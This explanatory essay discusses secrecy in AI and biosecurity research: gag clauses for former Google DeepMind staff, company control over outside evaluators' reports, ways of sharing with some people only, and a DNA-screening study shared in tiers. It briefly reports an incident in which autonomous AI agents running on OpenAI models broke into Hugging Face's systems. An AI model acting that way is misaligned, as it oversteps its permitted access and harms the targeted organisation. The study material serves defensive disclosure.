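Some experts stay silent about danger because they have signed a contract. In October 2026 two researchers who had left Google DeepMind in Britain publicly objected to a clause that banned them for life from criticising Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that one of them, Andreas Kirsch, had formally complained about the clause in September and that nothing had changed. Dozens of current staff then discussed it on an internal messaging system.

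Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and said a few days later that new contracts no longer restricted criticism after employment ended. It did not say whether it would change the old ones. British law already overrides any contract that forbids whistleblowing in the public interest, but that protection covers only certain kinds of wrongdoing and danger. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one employee told The Washington Post that an unenforceable clause could still intimidate people. A researcher would need to know the law well, and trust it, before risking her savings by speaking out.

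This clause would not protect the public from a dangerous idea, because it forbids criticism regardless of how hazardous the information is. A separate duty of confidentiality can cover technical secrets. An outsider who hears no warnings from a company's former staff should therefore find out what they signed before taking their silence as reassurance.

### Reports that companies did publish

The clearest recent example of openness followed an accident in July 2026, when autonomous AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate on its premises, and they published a report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. The investigators had noticed gaps in the data, and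 they received a fuller set of records only on the last visit.

OpenAI removed non-public information from the report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had lost nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this worry had affected what they wrote and what they cut.

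Readers learned far more from this report than they would have from silence. The admission also shows how a company can influence a report without censoring it, because investigators who want to be let back in have a reason to be gentle. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, made the same point to Reuters about all evaluators who depend on a company for access.

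In October, the companies and their outside evaluators were still arguing over who should control publication of the evaluators' findings. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that the evaluators should, but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies had sought strict control as late as 5 October, mainly to protect trade secrets, though Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted within days. Anthropic said this account did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could reveal whether it had made major cuts.

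That last rule places very little burden on a company. Readers who know that a cut exists and roughly what it concerns can ask about it. They still cannot tell whether it hid information about a weapon or a trade secret, and one person with experience of such negotiations said that the same facts are often both commercially valuable and necessary for judging the risk.

### Independent researchers and students

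Independent researchers now cannot read most of what company staff have learned, although the staff can read everything the independents publish. As a result, an independent researcher may spend months on a safety problem that a company solved last year, or on one that matters only for an outdated type of model. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

Freely available models reduce the damage. Mozilla cites an estimate that the best open models lag behind the best closed ones by about four months, so a student can experiment on something fairly close to the most advanced systems. But she usually cannot find out what data the model was trained on, which makes its behaviour harder to explain. A few projects share more, such as a public consortium in Switzerland that released its model together with the data and training code.

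Students also lose the chance to watch experts at work. They learn less from a finished proof or test score than from a record of failed attempts, which companies seldom publish. Someone who joins a leading company will see these records, so the companies are becoming the best places to learn the subject as well as to practise it. That gives a young researcher a strong reason to join one even if she would prefer to study its products from outside.

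### Ways of sharing with some people

Organisations can share part of what they know in several ways, and each removes some of the harm that silence causes.

| Arrangement | What it makes possible | What people still lose | Who stays shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Qualified people can check and extend the work | Time spent on applications, and open debate about the details | People without an institution to vouch for them |
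| Delayed release | Everybody learns the result eventually | Work that people do in ignorance before then | Everyone until the release date |
| Trusted reviewers | Somebody independent can catch errors and false alarms | The chance to check the verdict | Everyone except the reviewers |
| Private forums | Members can avoid repeating each other's work | Criticism from people with different assumptions | People whom no member knows, and many who must publish |
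| Written guidance | Newcomers can learn the limits without guessing | The withheld facts themselves | Everyone who needs those facts |
| Reading-group rules | Beginners can discuss published work without fear | Answers to the most alarming questions | People with no group to join |

*Tiered access* can apply to a model as well as to knowledge. OpenAI offers its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing. Giving such a tool to defenders first makes sense because they can repair the flaws before attackers have anything as good. But approved customers learn what the model finds, not how OpenAI built it, and students who want to become defenders have to train on something weaker.

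*Delayed release* works best with a fixed date, as it does for software flaws. A student starting a four-year doctorate can cope with papers that arrive six months late. But she can't plan around MIRI's policy, which allowed for "potentially very long delays", or around a committee that will publish a proof once it feels convinced. If the danger makes a fixed date impossible, an organisation can at least set a date to revisit the question. Conjecture planned to review its policy every quarter.

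*Trusted reviewers* are most useful for claims that nobody else may inspect. They can say whether an idea is new, whether it seems to work and whether the danger is plausible. Their judgement is worth less if the organisation chooses them, pays them and can decline to use them again, or if they all come from the same small circle. The four people Conjecture named as possible reviewers were all well-known figures in AI alignment, so they would have understood the company's worry but might also have shared its mistakes.

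*Private forums* have mostly remained proposals. In one, a group of AI safety laboratories would let independent researchers read their unpublished work if they promised to keep it secret and not to compete. The researchers would stay independent, and the laboratories would gain their help while giving up little. The proposer saw its main weakness, which is that academics and doctoral students need to publish and so could seldom join. Leaks are another weakness. Conjecture calculates that a forum of 300 people who are each 99 per cent reliable has only a 5 per cent chance of keeping all its secrets. Members could share failed experiments and early drafts, but the forum would be a poor place for anything truly dangerous.

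*Written guidance*, such as Bakerlee and Alexanian's text on biosecurity, takes little effort to produce and reaches people who know nobody in the field. Conjecture added short scenarios to its policy. In one, an employee thinks a planned experiment might make AI more capable but does not know whom to tell. Conjecture advised the employee to consider raising the matter privately with the project leader or the coordinator. Junior biosecurity researchers have complained that they cannot learn the limits by watching their seniors, who disagree with one another. A written rule would at least give everyone a definite position to debate.

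A reading group can turn such guidance into a few habits. Members might agree to discuss only published work, to talk about defences as much as threats, and not to invent new ways of causing harm. Anyone with a worrying idea would take it to one named person instead of the whole group. This arrangement depends on that person giving a useful answer. A student who is told only that the subject is too dangerous knows no more than before, but a good adviser can often tell her that the idea is old, that it would not work, or that a particular specialist should hear it.

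### A DNA-screening study

One biological study used several of these arrangements together. Companies that make DNA to order check each request against known dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a paper in *Science* about a weakness in those checks. AI tools can redesign a harmful protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, and the redesigned protein might still work. Most of the researchers came from Microsoft, DNA companies and biosecurity organisations.

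The researchers used freely available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through screening programs that DNA companies use, which missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers warned the people who could act, and developers improved their programs. The improved versions caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so this figure depends on software predictions of which variants were dangerous.

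The team then disclosed the weakness and published the general approach and results, but withheld the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds this material in tiers sorted by hazard. Anyone who wants it must say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use and protect the material. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to run the system for the long term. The plan allows for relaxing the restrictions later and for handing the material to another organisation if IBBIS can no longer look after it.

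No agency had been willing to pass on the withheld details of the bird flu papers, but IBBIS does so for this study. This arrangement also avoids two faults of informal secrecy, since the withheld material is archived and someone is responsible for deciding when to release it. Tessa Alexanian co-wrote both the study and the guidance that defends caution, so a cautious expert evidently doesn't have to stay silent.

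The circumstances were more favourable than is usual in biology, because a few developers could reduce the weakness, they had good reason to do so, and the researchers could reach them privately. The public paper may create an attention hazard, because attackers can learn from it that redesigned proteins can sometimes pass the checks. The researchers accepted this risk after the main defences had improved. DNA companies that had not yet updated their screening also needed to know about the problem.

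A biology student can learn about the weakness from the paper and choose to work on better screening. To test her own program on the original variants, she would have to apply for access, and the reviewers would probably trust her more easily if a university or a known supervisor supported the request. IBBIS could show how much this support matters by publishing how many people apply, how many it refuses, how long the others wait and what proportion have no institution supporting them.
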